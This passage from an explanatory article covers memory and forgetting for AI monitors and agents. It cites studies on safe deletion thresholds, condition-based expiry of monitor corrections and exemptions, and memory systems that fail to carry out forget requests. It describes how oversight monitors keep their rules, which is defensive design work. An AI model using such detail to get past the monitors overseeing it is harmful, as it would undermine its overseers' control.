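Medical records need a similar distinction, because an old test result may no longer describe a patient but still matter to a doctor. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (Haghifam, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that moves outdated facts from a current store to a history store, then uses a classifier to decide which of them are safe to delete. The classifier learned from examples that a language model had labelled as safe to forget, never to forget, or uncertain.

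They compared three ways of deciding what to delete:

| Method | Share of all memories deleted | Share of never-forget memories deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Strict limit, protecting uncertain facts too | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Looser limit, protecting only never-forget facts | 14.7% | 8.1% |
| Simple rule based on whether a fact is still current | 26.4% | 42.8% |

The simple rule deleted 264 of the 617 memories it should have kept, so being out of date turned out to be a poor reason to delete a fact.

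The looser limit shows how an average can fail to protect a rare class. Haghifam and colleagues set the classifier's threshold so that the expected loss, averaged over all types of fact, was at most 1%. But only 509 of the 7,073 types, or about 7%, were in the never-forget class, and only those types could add to the loss under the looser limit. Their average loss could reach about 14% without breaking it. Similarly, a monitoring team that promises to lose no more than 1% of its corrections could lose all its durable constraints if they make up less than 1% of the total, so it should set a separate limit for them.

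Strict review also keeps most of the facts that were safe to forget, because the classifier found only 16% of them. This is acceptable for a monitor, since a few thousand written rules take up almost no space, and an archived rule can't cause false alarms if the monitor no longer applies it.

### Conditions that end a fix

Some corrections are needed only until a certain event, and the person who adds one often knows what that event is. The log exemption should end when the company uninstalls the build tool, and a fix for one model's odd habit should end when that model leaves service. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes this kind of expiry for agent memories, with conditions such as the end of someone's role or the withdrawal of a permission. The expired entry no longer influences decisions but stays on file for audits.

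Tying a correction's expiry to a condition handles the cases where a fixed time limit fails. The exemption could last three days or three years, depending on how long the tool stays installed, and the backup ban would have no end condition. But a condition works only if something checks it. Software can check whether the build tool is still installed, but the monitoring team may not know that a contract has ended unless somebody in the legal department tells them. A review date is a useful safeguard because it prompts a person to confirm the condition without automatically removing the rule.

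The team should also record who set each condition and how to reverse it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, finds that many forgetting systems keep no such record. If uninstalling the tool from only one of two servers ends the exemption too early, reviewers need to be able to restore it quickly.

Removing an entry can be harder than deciding to remove it. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems on 135 requests to forget something, such as a home address. No system fully carried out more than 1.5% of the requests. Some still revealed the information when asked indirectly, and others deleted far more than the user wanted. The requests were made in ordinary conversation, and the systems had to work out which entries to delete. A rule memory in which each exemption has its own identifier should do much better.

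Even then, other parts of the system may contain copies of the rule. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* recommends checking summaries and derived rules separately, since deleting the original doesn't change them. When the company drops its build tool, the team would have to look for the exemption in the monitor's written policy, in any broader rule that now includes it, and in the labels of old log files queued for the next round of training.
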